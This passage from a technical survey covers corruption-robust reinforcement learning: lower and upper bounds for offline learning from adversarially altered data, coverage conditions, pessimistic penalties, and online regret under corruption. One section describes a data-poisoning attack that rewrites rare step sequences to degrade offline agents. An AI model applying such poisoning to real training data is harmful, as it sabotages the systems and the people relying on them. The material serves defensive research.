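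Splitting the data makes the noise in the targets easier to control in the proof, because the estimated values of the next states come from different tuples than those used at step h. The usual alternative, a proof that covers all the value functions the algorithm might produce, adds a factor of √d. According to Zhang and colleagues, a practical implementation does not need to split the data.

The two-place example from the first section shows how coverage limits an attack. A contributor could make the agent stay in the west by lowering the average recorded reward for staying in the east from 1.0 to below 0.875. If the four state-action pairs have equal shares of the data, ξ is 0.25, and an ε of 2 per cent lets the contributor falsify about 8 per cent of the tuples for staying in the east. Setting those rewards to 0 lowers the average to 0.92, so the agent still moves. This attack needs more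 than 12.5 per cent of the pair's tuples, which requires an ε above about 3.1 per cent. If staying in the east made up only a tenth of the data, an ε just above 1.25 per cent would be enough.

### The guarantee and the gap in H

To bound the suboptimality of the final policy, Zhang and colleagues combine the oracle's error at each step with the classic result that the loss is at most 2H times the largest error in any single backup. If rewards have noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the targets is at most σ + H, because the value of the next state can vary by up to H. With high probability, the suboptimality is at most

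c · ((σ + H)√(H³ · poly(d)/N)/ξ + (σ + H)H²ε/ξ).

The term with N falls below the other once N exceeds order poly(d)/(Hε²), and further data then barely improve the bound.

If coverage is as even as possible, ξ is of order 1/d. With σ at most H, the corruption term becomes H³dε. It grows with d and ε at the same rate as the lower bound Hdε, so no algorithm can avoid the factor of d or the linear dependence on ε. The algorithm does not require ε or ξ as inputs, provided that the regression method does not.

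The bound is informative only if ε is at most ξ. Above that level, the adversary can corrupt all the data in the least sampled direction, and the recorded rewards no longer constrain the estimate there. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient for a useful guarantee. No policy can lose more than H, so, ignoring constants, H³dε is informative only when ε is below 1/(H²d). With 50 pairs and 20 steps, this means fewer than one false tuple in 20,000. At one in 20,000, the best possible algorithm's loss per episode lies between a lower bound of order 0.05 and an upper bound of 20, the most an agent could earn.

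The two bounds differ by a factor of H², and part of this gap may be slack in the upper bound. Of the upper bound's three factors of H, one comes from the range of the targets and another from adding up errors over the episode. The third covers the case in which all the false tuples fall into the same part of the split dataset and make up a fraction Hε of it, which is very unlikely when a large dataset is split at random. In the two-place example with an ε of 2 per cent, the corruption term is 2 × 4 × 0.08 = 0.64 without reward noise and constants, whereas the attack described above causes no loss. Zhang and colleagues list the dependence on H among their open problems.

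### The same limit for other measures of corruption

Later lower bounds measure the budget by the total size of the changes. In their paper on general function approximation, Ye and colleagues write ζ for the total change to the Bellman backups at the states and actions recorded in n episodes. Rewards are scaled so that no episode's return exceeds 1. For linear MDPs with d features and the most even coverage possible, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order dζ/n, even if it is given ζ. With 50 features, 1,000 episodes and a ζ of 10, this is about 0.5 up to a constant factor, or half the largest possible return.

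The proof adapts the two environments above. Each reward is now either 0 or 1/H, and erasing a reward of 1/H uses up 1/H of ζ. The bound increases when coverage is less even, because the adversary can concentrate on a pair with fewer records.

Ye and colleagues give an algorithm for the same setting whose corruption term is also of order dζ/n, so there is no gap in H in these units. The algorithm gives less weight to tuples whose features are unusual in the dataset, where a false target would have the most influence. The proof also sums the corruption across steps, so budget used at one step is unavailable at another, whereas the argument of Zhang and colleagues allows the largest error at every step.

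A rough conversion suggests that this also closes the gap for a corrupted fraction when the false rewards stay within the legal range. A fraction ε of the nH tuples is εnH tuples, each of which changes a backup by at most 1/H, so ζ is at most εn and dζ/n is at most dε. Multiplying by H to return to rewards between 0 and 1 at each step gives Hdε, the order of the original lower bound. A false next state, however, can change a backup by as much as 1, so ζ can reach εnH and the same conversion gives H²dε. The settings also differ, since this adversary interferes while the episodes are being recorded, the dataset must cover the features well at every step, and the learner must know ζ.

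The limit also holds when the adversary alters only transitions, as in the model-based paper by Ye and colleagues. The lower bound there uses a state in which one of d − 1 candidate actions leads to the better of two outcomes with probability 0.5 + η, and the others do so with probability 0.5 − η. Whenever the recorded agent takes the best action, the adversary lowers that action's probability of the better outcome to 0.5 − η. All the candidates then produce the same data, so the learner can only guess which one is best.

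Here the budget ρ is the proportional change in transition probabilities, summed over the n episodes at the step where this sum is largest. If η is 0.1, each intervention raises the probability of the worse outcome from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds 0.5 to ρ.

Ye and colleagues express both their bounds in terms of a coefficient, Cov, which measures how well the dataset distinguishes between possible transition models. In well-covered linear MDPs, Cov is of order 1/d.

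| | Zhang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues, general function approximation | Ye and colleagues, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | Whole tuples | Rewards and transitions | Transitions only |
| What the budget counts | Fraction ε of tuples | Total change to backups, ζ | Total proportional change to transition probabilities, ρ |
| Reward scale | Mean at most 1 per step | At most 1 per episode | At most 1 per episode |
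| Unavoidable loss, up to constants | Hdε | dζ/n | ρ/(n · Cov) |
| Corruption term of the algorithm | H³dε | dζ/n | Hρ/(n · Cov) |

The model-based bounds differ by a factor of H, perhaps partly because of how they are written. In the environments used for the lower bound, an agent reaches the critical state at any given step in only about one episode in H, so Cov scales as 1/H. Writing the bound in terms of d instead of Cov would therefore make a factor of H explicit. Ye and colleagues leave open whether a lower bound with an additional factor of H holds when Cov is fixed.

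## Data coverage, and whether the learner must know the budget

The guarantees of the last section require uniform coverage, which stored records often lack. A weaker condition requires coverage only of the states and actions that a comparison policy visits. Learners can still withstand corruption under this condition, but their guarantees are weaker, and they must know how much corruption to expect.

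### The relative condition number

Zhang and colleagues measure how well a dataset covers a comparison policy π̃ by the relative condition number κ. Let d^π̃(s, a) be the share of its steps at which π̃ visits state s and takes action a, averaged over the episode. Let Σ_π̃ be the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ over this distribution, and Σ_ν the same average over the data-collecting distribution ν. Then

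κ = max over w of (wᵀ Σ_π̃ w) / (wᵀ Σ_ν w),

where 0/0 counts as 0. In the tabular case, this reduces to a ratio of frequencies,

κ = max over (s, a) of d^π̃(s, a) / ν(s, a).

A κ of 10 means that π̃ takes some action ten times as often as it occurs in the data, and that no action has a higher ratio. Coverage is partial if κ is finite for the comparison policy of interest.

Suppose a dataset for the two-place example contains 1,000 tuples, none of which records a move from the east. The table shows how often three policies take each action when every episode starts in the west.

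| State and action | Tuples | ν | Best policy | Always stay | Always move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, stay | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| West, move | 300 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| East, stay | 200 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| East, move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| κ | | | 2 | 2 | Infinite |

The smallest eigenvalue ξ of Σ_ν is zero here, so the dataset lacks uniform coverage and the earlier guarantee does not apply. But the best policy never takes the action missing from the data, and κ for that policy is only 2. If a dataset has uniform coverage, κ is at most 1/ξ for every policy. In a linear MDP with fewer features than state-action pairs, κ can be finite even if π̃ visits pairs that never occur in the data, provided their feature vectors are linear combinations of recorded ones.

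### Pessimism when some of the data are false

Without uniform coverage, a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate is vulnerable, because estimates based on few records are the easiest to inflate. An adversary with a budget of 1 per cent could insert ten false records of moving from the east, each with a reward of 1. Because there are no genuine records of this action, its estimated reward would be 1 instead of 0.1, the same as for staying.

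Pessimism protects against this. At each backup, the learner subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), which the literature confusingly calls a bonus, from the estimated action-value. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step, Zhang and colleagues show that

SubOpt(π̂, π̃) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π̃[Γₕ(s, a)],

where π̂ is the learned policy. The reason is that each penalised estimate lies between the correct backup and a value 2Γₕ below it. The learner therefore never overrates an action. It can underrate the actions of π̃, but by no more than 2Γₕ at each step. Since the expectation covers only what π̃ does, a huge penalty for moving from the east costs nothing in a comparison with the best policy. On clean data, this means that a pessimistic learner with enough tuples eventually does as well as any policy the dataset covers.

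With corrupted data, the difficulty is to choose a penalty that is large enough, using only the corrupted data. Without uniform coverage, the robust regression method guarantees only that its squared prediction error is small on average over ν. With plenty of data, and reward noise no larger than H, this average is of order H²ε. In a table, a pair with share ν(s, a) contributes ν(s, a) times its squared error to the average, so its squared error is at most of order H²ε/ν(s, a). Taking the square root gives a penalty of

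H√(ε/ν(s, a)).

The penalty scales with √ε because the regression guarantee limits squared errors. For linear MDPs, Zhang and colleagues replace 1/√ν(s, a) with √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of the pair. Up to a constant factor, Λ is the average of φφᵀ in the corrupted data plus (ε + λ) times the identity matrix, where λ is a small number that shrinks as data accumulate. Λ includes ε because the adversary may also replace states and actions, so some of the apparent coverage may be fake.

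To get from the penalty to a guarantee, one averages it over the pairs that π̃ visits. In a table, the average of 1/ν(s, a) under d^π̃ is the sum of d^π̃(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all pairs, which is at most dκ because there are d pairs and no ratio exceeds κ. The average of 1/√ν(s, a) is then at most √(dκ). Multiplying by H√ε for each of H steps gives a suboptimality of order

H²√(dκε).

The theorem for linear MDPs has an extra factor of √d, making the corruption term H²d√(κε). The extra factor comes from the length of the correct weight vector, which can be as large as H√d. If that length does not grow with d, the factor disappears.

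In the two-place example, d is 4 and κ is 2. When ε is 1 per cent, even the smaller expression, H²√(dκε), is 1.13. That is more than the 1.1 that the best policy earns from the west, so the guarantee is vacuous. When ε is 0.01 per cent, the expression is 0.11, so cutting the corruption by a factor of 100 improves the guarantee by a factor of only 10.

In the tabular case, the learner can avoid the √ε dependence. An adversary who concentrates on one state-action pair can falsify a fraction ε/ν(s, a) of its tuples. If the false targets stay within the legal range, this shifts the average target by at most Hε/ν(s, a). A penalty of this size, averaged in the same way, gives a guarantee of order H²dκε, or 0.32 when ε is 1 per cent. Like the earlier lower bound Hdε, this guarantee is linear in ε. For linear MDPs with partial coverage, Zhang and colleagues leave the gap between ε and √ε as an open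 problem.

### Two penalties in a simulation

The penalty Hε/ν(s, a) also has a linear version, Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), which Lykouris and colleagues had used for online learning. Zhang and colleagues compared it in simulation with their own, H√ε·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). They drew a million three-dimensional feature vectors from a truncated Gaussian, with ε set to 0.01 and H to 1. They kept two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix at 1 and gradually lowered the third, λ_min, to worsen coverage. Over 1,000 test vectors, they averaged each penalty and the largest error an adversary could cause by falsifying rewards and next states.

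With good coverage, the penalty linear in ε was only slightly above the largest possible error, while the square-root penalty was much larger than necessary. As λ_min fell, the square-root penalty hardly changed, but the linear penalty grew rapidly even though the largest possible error stayed bounded.

A short calculation reproduces this pattern. Ignoring regularisation, the root-mean-square size of the linear penalty is ε√(2 + 1/λ_min), and that of the square-root penalty is √(3ε), which is about 0.17 when ε is 0.01, regardless of λ_min. At the same ε, the linear penalty is about 0.017 when λ_min is 1, a tenth of the square-root penalty. The two are equal when λ_min is about 1/300, and at 1/10,000 the linear penalty is about 1. Regularisation eventually caps the linear penalty, but the cap is proportional to the number of samples, so collecting more data makes the worst case worse. Neither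 penalty is tight throughout, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a linear dependence on ε would probably require a new penalty.

### Giving uncertain samples less weight

Ye and colleagues, in their paper on general function approximation, get rid of the square root by changing the regression as well as the penalty. As before, n is the number of episodes, ζ is the total change to the Bellman backups, and no episode earns more than 1. To give isolated samples less weight, the algorithm divides each sample's squared error by a number σᵢ², which is larger the more isolated the sample is. For linear functions,

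σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α), uᵢ = √(φᵢᵀ Λ⁻¹ φᵢ), Λ = Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ/σⱼ²,

apart from a small regularising term in Λ. The uncertainty uᵢ has a simple interpretation, since 1/uᵢ² is the effective number of samples in the direction of φᵢ. For nonlinear functions such as neural networks, uᵢ is the largest disagreement at sample i between two candidate functions, relative to their disagreement over the whole dataset.

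The parameter α sets how isolated a sample must be before it loses weight. Ye and colleagues make it proportional to H/ζ, so that more corruption leads to more down-weighting. The weights and uncertainties depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with every σᵢ² equal to 1 and recalculates until no σᵢ² more than doubles in a round. The result satisfies the definition to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough for the proof.

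In a table, all m records of a state-action pair have the same weight, so weighting does not change their average. It does change the penalty, which is proportional to the uncertainty uᵢ. If α is 0.1, a pair with 100 or more records keeps its full weight and has an uncertainty of 1/√m. For a pair with 25 records, the definition gives σᵢ² = 4, so the records count as only 6.25 and the uncertainty is 0.4 instead of 0.2. In general, the uncertainty of a down-weighted pair is 1/(αm). Because 1/α is proportional to ζ, the penalty is proportional to ζ/m, the most that a total corruption of ζ can shift the average of m records. With general features, weighting also changes the fit, since it prevents an isolated false sample from distorting the estimates for other states and actions.

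The guarantee uses a coverage coefficient, CC, which compares the uncertainty at the states and actions of the optimal policy with the amount of data. Up to logarithms, the suboptimality is at most of order

H√(CC · ln 𝒩 / n) + ζ · CC/n,

where ln 𝒩 measures the size of the function class. The first term is sampling error, and the second is linear in the corruption. In a table, the weights cancel, and CC at a given step is the sum of d^π⋆(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all pairs. This is at most dκ, with κ calculated for that step, so partial coverage is enough for a linear dependence on corruption.

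With general features, the weights do not cancel, and CC may depend on ζ. To remove this dependence, Ye and colleagues assume a "well-explored dataset", meaning that for some constant C > 0, any two candidate functions whose largest difference is D have a squared difference that averages at least C·D² over the data. The corruption term is then ζ/(nC). For linear functions, the assumption amounts to uniform coverage, and C is of order 1/d when coverage is as even as possible, which gives the rate dζ/n reported in the last section. The paper's abstract mentions single-policy coverage, but the final rate depends on this stronger assumption. The linear rate in the model-based paper by Ye and colleagues also assumes uniform coverage.

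Where the assumption holds, the improvement is large. Ye and colleagues restate the partial-coverage bound of Zhang and colleagues in their own units as d√(ζ/n). With 10,000 episodes, 10 features and a ζ of 100, that bound is 1, which is the most an episode can earn, whereas dζ/n is 0.1.

### When only a few features matter

All these bounds, and the number of samples required, grow with the number of features d. When there are more features than samples, the bounds guarantee nothing, even for clean data. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner does not know which. The adversary may corrupt whole trajectories, up to a fraction ε of them.

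Under uniform coverage, it is enough to replace the regression method in robust least-squares value iteration with one designed for sparse problems, which gives a corruption term of order H³s√ε/ξ. The number of features, d, then enters the bound only through logarithms. For the same setting, where each feature may be as large as 1, Tran and colleagues give the non-sparse method's rate as √d·ε/ξ, up to factors of H. Ignoring those factors, the sparse bound is smaller only if s, the number of relevant features, is below √(dε). With 5 relevant features out of a million and an ε of 1 per cent, s√ε is 0.5 and √d·ε is 10. With 5 out of 10,000 and an ε of 0.01 per cent, s√ε is 0.05 and √d·ε is 0.01, so the non-sparse bound is better if there are enough samples for it to apply.

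Under partial coverage, the usual proof for pessimistic value iteration fails. The penalty must exceed the error at every state-action pair, and the error can involve any 2s of the d features. The learner does not know which ones, so it must assume the worst set at each pair. Tran and colleagues illustrate the effect with features that are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. Any fixed set of 2s features contains s ones on average, but if d is well above 4s, at least 2s of the features are almost always ones, so the worst set contains only ones. Before the square root is taken, the penalty is therefore about twice what a single fixed set would require.

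A factor of two would be harmless, but the factor is larger when features are rarely active. If each of 1,000 features equals 1 with probability 0.02, a fixed set of ten contains 0.2 ones on average, while the worst set of ten usually contains ten ones. This gap is a weakness of the proof technique and does not show that value iteration must perform badly on sparse problems.

The solution is an actor-critic method, which alternates between changing a policy (the actor) and evaluating it (the critic). Value iteration estimates the values first and then chooses a policy that favours actions with inflated estimates, so every estimate needs its own penalty. In the actor-critic method of Tran and colleagues, the policy is fixed before the critic evaluates it. The critic then picks the value function that gives this policy the lowest value at the starting state, out of all those that fit the data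 well enough. The method therefore needs a pessimistic estimate only of that one value, not of the value at every state and action.

With enough data, the suboptimality is of order H³√(κsε), where κ is now defined over only vectors w with at most 2s non-zero entries. However, this rate requires a regression method that searches over subsets of features, which is computationally intractable in general. With an efficient regression method, the rate worsens to H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4). When ε is 0.01 per cent, this raises the factor that depends on ε from 0.01 to 0.1. Even with efficient regression, the critic must search over functions with at most s features, and Tran and colleagues know of no way to do this in polynomial time without further assumptions.

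| | Coverage | Corruption term, up to constants and logarithms | Does the learner need the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Uniform | H³ε/ξ | No, if the regression method does not |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partial | H²d√(κε) | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues, general function approximation | Well-explored dataset | ζ/(nC) | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues, intractable regression | Partial | H³√(κsε) | Yes |
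| Tran and colleagues, efficient regression | Partial | H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4) | Yes |

### Why the learner must know the budget

The algorithms for partial coverage all use the amount of corruption as an input, either to set the penalty or to decide which value functions fit the data well enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because no learner can do well on both clean and corrupted data without knowing which it has, even if it knows how much the adversary would have altered.

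The proof needs only a bandit with two actions, or arms, and rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 tuples and ε is 5 per cent, so an adversary, if there is one, may alter 500. A rare arm accounts for 1,000 tuples, or 10 per cent, and has an observed mean reward of 0.75. A common arm accounts for the other 9,000 and has an observed mean of 0.5. Two different worlds can produce this dataset.

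| | Honest world | Corrupted world |
|---|---|---|
| True mean of the rare arm | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| True mean of the common arm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the adversary does | Nothing | Changes 500 of the rare arm's rewards from 0 to 1 |
| Recorded rewards of 1 for the rare arm | 750 | 250 + 500 = 750 |
| Better arm | Rare | Common |
| κ for the better arm | 1/0.1 = 10 | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 |
| Loss from choosing the rare arm | 0 | 0.25 |
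| Loss from choosing the common arm | 0.25 | 0 |

A learner whose suboptimality on clean data approaches zero as the dataset grows must choose the rare arm when it sees data like these, because the data may be clean. It then loses 0.25 in the corrupted world. A learner that chooses the common arm instead loses 0.25 in the honest world, and more data of the same kind will not reduce this loss. A learner that chooses each arm half of the time loses 0.125 in both worlds, so it does not converge on clean data either.

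Knowing the budget resolves the ambiguity. A learner told that ε is zero trusts the observed means and chooses the rare arm. If told that ε is 5 per cent, it can work out that the adversary could have raised the rare arm's mean by up to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the common arm's by up to 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.25 for the rare arm and about 0.44 for the common arm, so the learner chooses the common arm. It therefore chooses correctly in both worlds if it is told the true budget, which it cannot infer from the data.

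An upper bound on the budget is a poor substitute for knowing the budget unless the bound is tight. A learner that always assumes a 5 per cent budget is safe when the data are corrupted but loses 0.25 when they are clean, however much data it has.

The general theorem makes the rare arm as rare as the budget allows. Its share of the data equals ε, so the adversary can rewrite all of its records. The observed mean is 1, and the true mean is 1 in the honest world and 0 in the corrupted one. For any ε up to one half, a learner that converges on clean data loses at least 0.5 in the corrupted world, with probability at least 1/4. (The figure of 1/4 arises in the same way as in the last section's lower bound.)

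When ε is 0.1 per cent, a learner that knows the budget has a guarantee of order √(dκε), which is about 0.045 in the corrupted world, where d is 2 and κ is close to 1. A learner that converges on clean data but does not know the budget loses 0.5. Reducing ε further improves the informed learner's guarantee but leaves the other learner's loss at 0.5. This constant loss is a stronger result than the Hdε lower bound, which tends to zero with ε.

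Under uniform coverage, an arm's share of the data can no longer be as small as the budget. If each of two arms has half of the data, an adversary with a budget of 5 per cent can change the difference between their observed means by at most 0.1. A learner that trusts the data therefore loses at most about 0.1. With a budget of 0.1 per cent, it loses at most about 0.002. More generally, the loss from trusting the data is of order ε/ξ. This loss shrinks with ε without any adjustment by the learner, so the algorithm for uniform coverage does not need to know ε.

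A learner that can collect more data avoids the problem for another reason. Its data-collecting distribution is no longer fixed, so it can try both arms 5,000 times each. An adversary who corrupts 5 per cent of these 10,000 trials can raise the rare arm's observed mean from 0.25 to at most 0.35, still clearly below 0.5. If the arm's true mean were 0.75, its observed mean would be at least 0.65. This is how online learners can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption.

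The theorem also does not rule out offline learners that tolerate a vanishing fraction of corruption without knowing its exact amount. If ζ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest setting α to order 1/√n, based on results from online learning, where this choice keeps the error at the same order as in the uncorrupted case as long as ζ is at most of order √n. This still assumes a limit on the budget. For a million episodes, the limit is a total corruption of about 1,000, or an average of 0.1 per cent of the largest possible return per episode, and the permitted share falls as the dataset grows. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues treat α as a parameter to tune. In the two-arm example, tuning on the stored data could not reveal the right value, because the data are the same in both worlds.

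### Coverage over sequences of steps

If guarantees depend on coverage, an attacker may try to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues do this with whole sequences of steps. They start from a single-step coefficient C, which is essentially the tabular κ for a target policy π, and define its counterpart for sequences τ of l consecutive states and actions:

C_τ = max over τ of d^π(τ)/μ(τ),

where d^π(τ) is the probability of the sequence under π and μ(τ) its probability in the data. If the data contain the target policy's action half of the time at each of five steps, they contain the whole sequence of actions only once in 32 times, so C_τ is 32 although the ratio at each step is only 2. From the inequality C_τ ≤ Cˡ, Zhou and colleagues derive a bound on the error in action-values over a sequence,

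error ≤ 2R_max · Cˡ · e/(1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest reward, γ the discount factor and e the regression error on the data. They conclude that poor coverage of sequences amplifies errors exponentially.

Their attack tries to remove rare sequences from the dataset. It first groups similar state-action pairs into clusters (eight in one task) and represents every stretch of five steps by its sequence of clusters, counting immediate repetitions once. For example, a drive that goes straight for two steps, turns for two and goes straight again becomes "straight, turn, straight". The attacker finds the rarest of these patterns and changes the states and actions in them by at most 5 per cent. It tries several changes and keeps the one that turns the rare pattern into the most common one. In a stronger version, the attacker trains an agent on the clean data and clusters the features its network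 learned instead of the raw states and actions.

The experiments cover three simulated robots and a driving task, with four offline learning algorithms. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the average return fell by 83 per cent when the attacker used raw data and by 90 per cent when it used learned features. For conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm, the return on the walking robot Walker2D fell from 3,132 to 438 under the raw-data attack and to 263 under the learned-feature attack. The raw-data attack did less damage in the driving task, where it reduced the return by 67 to 71 per cent. On Walker2D, an attacker with access to only 1 per cent of the dataset still reduced the return by 70 per cent. None of the four algorithms uses robust regression or a penalty for corruption, so these losses do not contradict the guarantees above.

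The exponential bound does not explain the losses. It only limits how large the error can be, and Zhou and colleagues give no example in which the error grows like Cˡ. The exponential growth comes from their method of proof, since the single-step result they start from also gives a better bound. That result limits the average gap between optimal and actual values at the states the policy visits. Because the gap is never negative, adding it up over l steps gives a bound proportional to l · C, up to a factor that depends only on γ. With a C of 2, Cˡ is 32 for five steps and about a million for twenty, while l · C is 10 and 40.

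C_τ is also a poor measure of the attack's effect, because its definition includes only sequences that occur in the data. If the attacker erases a rare sequence completely, C_τ may fall even though coverage has become worse. By contrast, κ would become infinite if the data lost all records of an action that the comparison policy takes.

Some of the experimental comparisons suggest that sequences matter a little. Poisoning five consecutive steps reduced the return by 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for five scattered steps. A version of conservative Q-learning that uses five-step returns lost 91 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the one-step version. Other comparisons point away from coverage as the main cause. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the rare sequences, which removes the same coverage, they harmed the agents less than when the attack rewrote them, so the false content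 of the rewritten records must account for the difference. Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions and does not estimate action-values, lost 67 to 89 per cent of its return under the raw-data attack, so a bound on errors in action-values cannot explain that loss. The experiments used one random seed per environment and had no error bars, so differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret, but chance is unlikely to account for losses of 80 or 90 per cent across so many combinations of task and algorithm.

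## How regret grows with corruption in online episodic learning

An online learner should have regret of order √T on clean data, and its regret should rise only gradually with the worst-case corruption C. Ideally, it achieves this without knowing C. No offline learner can adapt to an unknown C under partial coverage, but an online learner can use new episodes to test its assumptions. For tabular problems, online algorithms have achieved a regret bound of order √T + C, which is the best possible.

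Standard optimistic algorithms fall far short of this. Suppose that episodes last one step, and that a good action always gives a reward of 0.6 and another always gives 0.5. In episode t, a typical learner scores each action by adding a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to its average reward, where n is the number of times the learner has tried it, then takes the action with the highest score. An adversary sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner tries the good action. After 74 such trials, the good action's score stays below 0.5 for the rest of 10,000 episodes, so the learner stops trying it. The adversary has altered rewards by at most about 44 in total, but the learner loses more than 990 in reward. Over a million episodes, altering rewards by about 67 in total makes the learner lose almost 100,000. Lykouris and colleagues note that corruption in the first episodes irrevocably damages standard algorithms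 because they explore then.

### When the learner knows C

A learner that knows the total corruption C can protect itself with a larger bonus. In the tabular setting, this corruption shifts the average of n records by at most C/n. If the learner adds C/n to its usual bonus, no attack within the budget can push a good action's estimated value plus bonus below its true value.

The larger bonus also makes the learner try poor actions more often. Each extra trial adds at most about twice the current bonus to the regret, and the sum C/1 + C/2 + C/3 + … grows only as C times a logarithm. The extra regret over all SA state-action pairs is therefore of order SAC. Wei and colleagues give the regret of one such learner, a variant of the optimistic algorithm UCBVI, as √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, up to powers of H and logarithms.

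Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) are credited with an algorithm whose regret depends optimally on the total corruption C when C is known, and with the matching lower bound of order √T + C. A simple example shows why the lower bound includes C. Suppose that one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the adversary makes both give 0 in the first 1,000 episodes. The learner can't tell which action is better during those episodes, so it loses 500 in reward on average if each action is equally likely to be the better one. The corruption is 1 per episode, or 1,000 in total.

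### Bounds for an unknown C

Lykouris and colleagues gave the first guarantee for an unknown amount of corruption in both rewards and transitions. Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel, some of which play far fewer episodes than others. If the adversary corrupts 64 episodes, a learner that plays one episode in 64 encounters about one corrupted episode, so its estimates are more reliable. The algorithm uses these estimates to correct the learners that play more often.

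In bandit problems, such learners can eliminate bad actions and choose at random among the rest. With longer episodes, this explores far too little, for the same reason that purely random exploration does. Lykouris and colleagues therefore combine elimination with optimism. They also schedule episodes carefully, since each learner needs data about the states that the other learners' policies reach. The resulting regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C². C multiplies √T because the reliable learner plays so rarely. While it collects the evidence to correct a mistake, the faster learners may repeat that mistake in about C times as many episodes.

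Chen and colleagues made the dependence on C additive by treating every policy as an arm of a bandit. With five states, ten actions and 20 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies, but the number of episodes needed to evaluate them all grows only with the logarithm of that count, because one episode gives information about many policies. Estimating every policy's value to within e takes on the order of 1/e² episodes, ignoring the logarithm. A corruption of C spread over that many episodes adds only Ce² to the error. With e = 0.01 and C = 50, that is 0.005.

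In one version of the algorithm, the learner never permanently eliminates a policy. It evaluates policies that look bad less often, so a good policy that looked bad because of early corruption can recover. The worst-case regret is of order √T + C², but the learner must track every policy, which is computationally infeasible except in tiny problems.

Wei and colleagues then achieved √T + C with an efficient algorithm that does not need to know C. The table compares the four bounds for T = 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on S, A and H. Because rewards are scaled so that no episode earns more than 1, a bound above 10,000 is vacuous.

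| | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | Vacuous above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 1,200 | 20,100 | 1,100,100 | C ≈ 61 |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 200 | 10,100 | 1,000,100 | C ≈ 99 |
| Wu and colleagues (C known) | √T + C | 110 | 200 | 1,100 | C = 9,900 |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 110 | 200 | 1,100 | C = 9,900 |

The first two bounds become vacuous when C is of order √T, so the corruption they tolerate, as a share of all episodes, shrinks as T grows. For the bound of Lykouris and colleagues, that share is about 0.6 per cent of 10,000 episodes but only 0.06 per cent of a million. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the later papers, because Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes without regard to the size of each change. An adversary who changes each of 10,000 episodes by 0.01 has a C of 10,000 by their measure and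 100 by that of Wei and colleagues.

The omitted factors matter in practice, since with 50 state-action pairs the term SAC reaches 10,000 when C is only 200. Dividing this term by T gives SA · C/T, which has the same form as the offline loss dε, with C/T in place of the corrupted fraction ε.

### How reward comparisons expose a wrong assumption

Wei and colleagues treat the unknown C as a model selection problem. They run several copies of a learner that needs to know C, each assuming a different value, and look for evidence that an assumed value is wrong.

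For T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the first copy assumes that C is at most 128, the next 256, then 512, and so on up to 16,384. Starting below √T is unnecessary because the bound contains √T anyway. In each episode, the algorithm picks a copy at random, with probabilities set so that the first copy plays about half of the episodes, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.

A copy that plays a quarter of the episodes is exposed to about a quarter of the corruption. The copy designed for a total of 256 plays a quarter of the episodes, so it only has to withstand 64, and the same is true of the copy designed for 512, which plays an eighth. Because protection adds about the same regret to each copy, running them together raises the regret by only a logarithmic factor.

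The algorithm then compares the copies' rewards. Suppose the true C is 1,000 and the adversary has misled the first copy into a policy that earns 0.4 per episode, while the copy that assumes 1,024 earns 0.6. To put the totals on the same scale, the algorithm divides each copy's total reward by the fraction of episodes it ran. After 8,500 episodes, the scaled totals are 3,400 and 5,100, a difference of 1,700.

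The algorithm allows for innocent explanations before it acts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it allows 128 + 1,024 = 1,152 for the corruption the two copies assume, and about 500 for slow learning and chance. The difference exceeds the sum of these, so the algorithm discards the first copy and starts again with the copy that assumes 256 playing half of the episodes. By then, the misled copy has lost 0.2 in each of about 4,250 episodes, or 850, which is of the same order as C. (With the constants in the actual test, 8,500 episodes would be too few to trigger it.)

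As long as the true corruption is below 128, every copy's assumption is correct, and Wei and colleagues prove that with high probability no comparison triggers a restart. The algorithm does not need to detect every wrong assumption, because at least one copy always assumes enough corruption. If no comparison triggers a restart, the other copies' scaled rewards cannot be far below that copy's.

A more elaborate version replaces √T with the smaller of √T and 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. If Δ is 0.1, 1/Δ is 10, whereas √T is 100 after 10,000 episodes. This improvement requires a unique best policy. Δ can easily be zero, because two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches have the same value.

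### The computational price in linear MDPs

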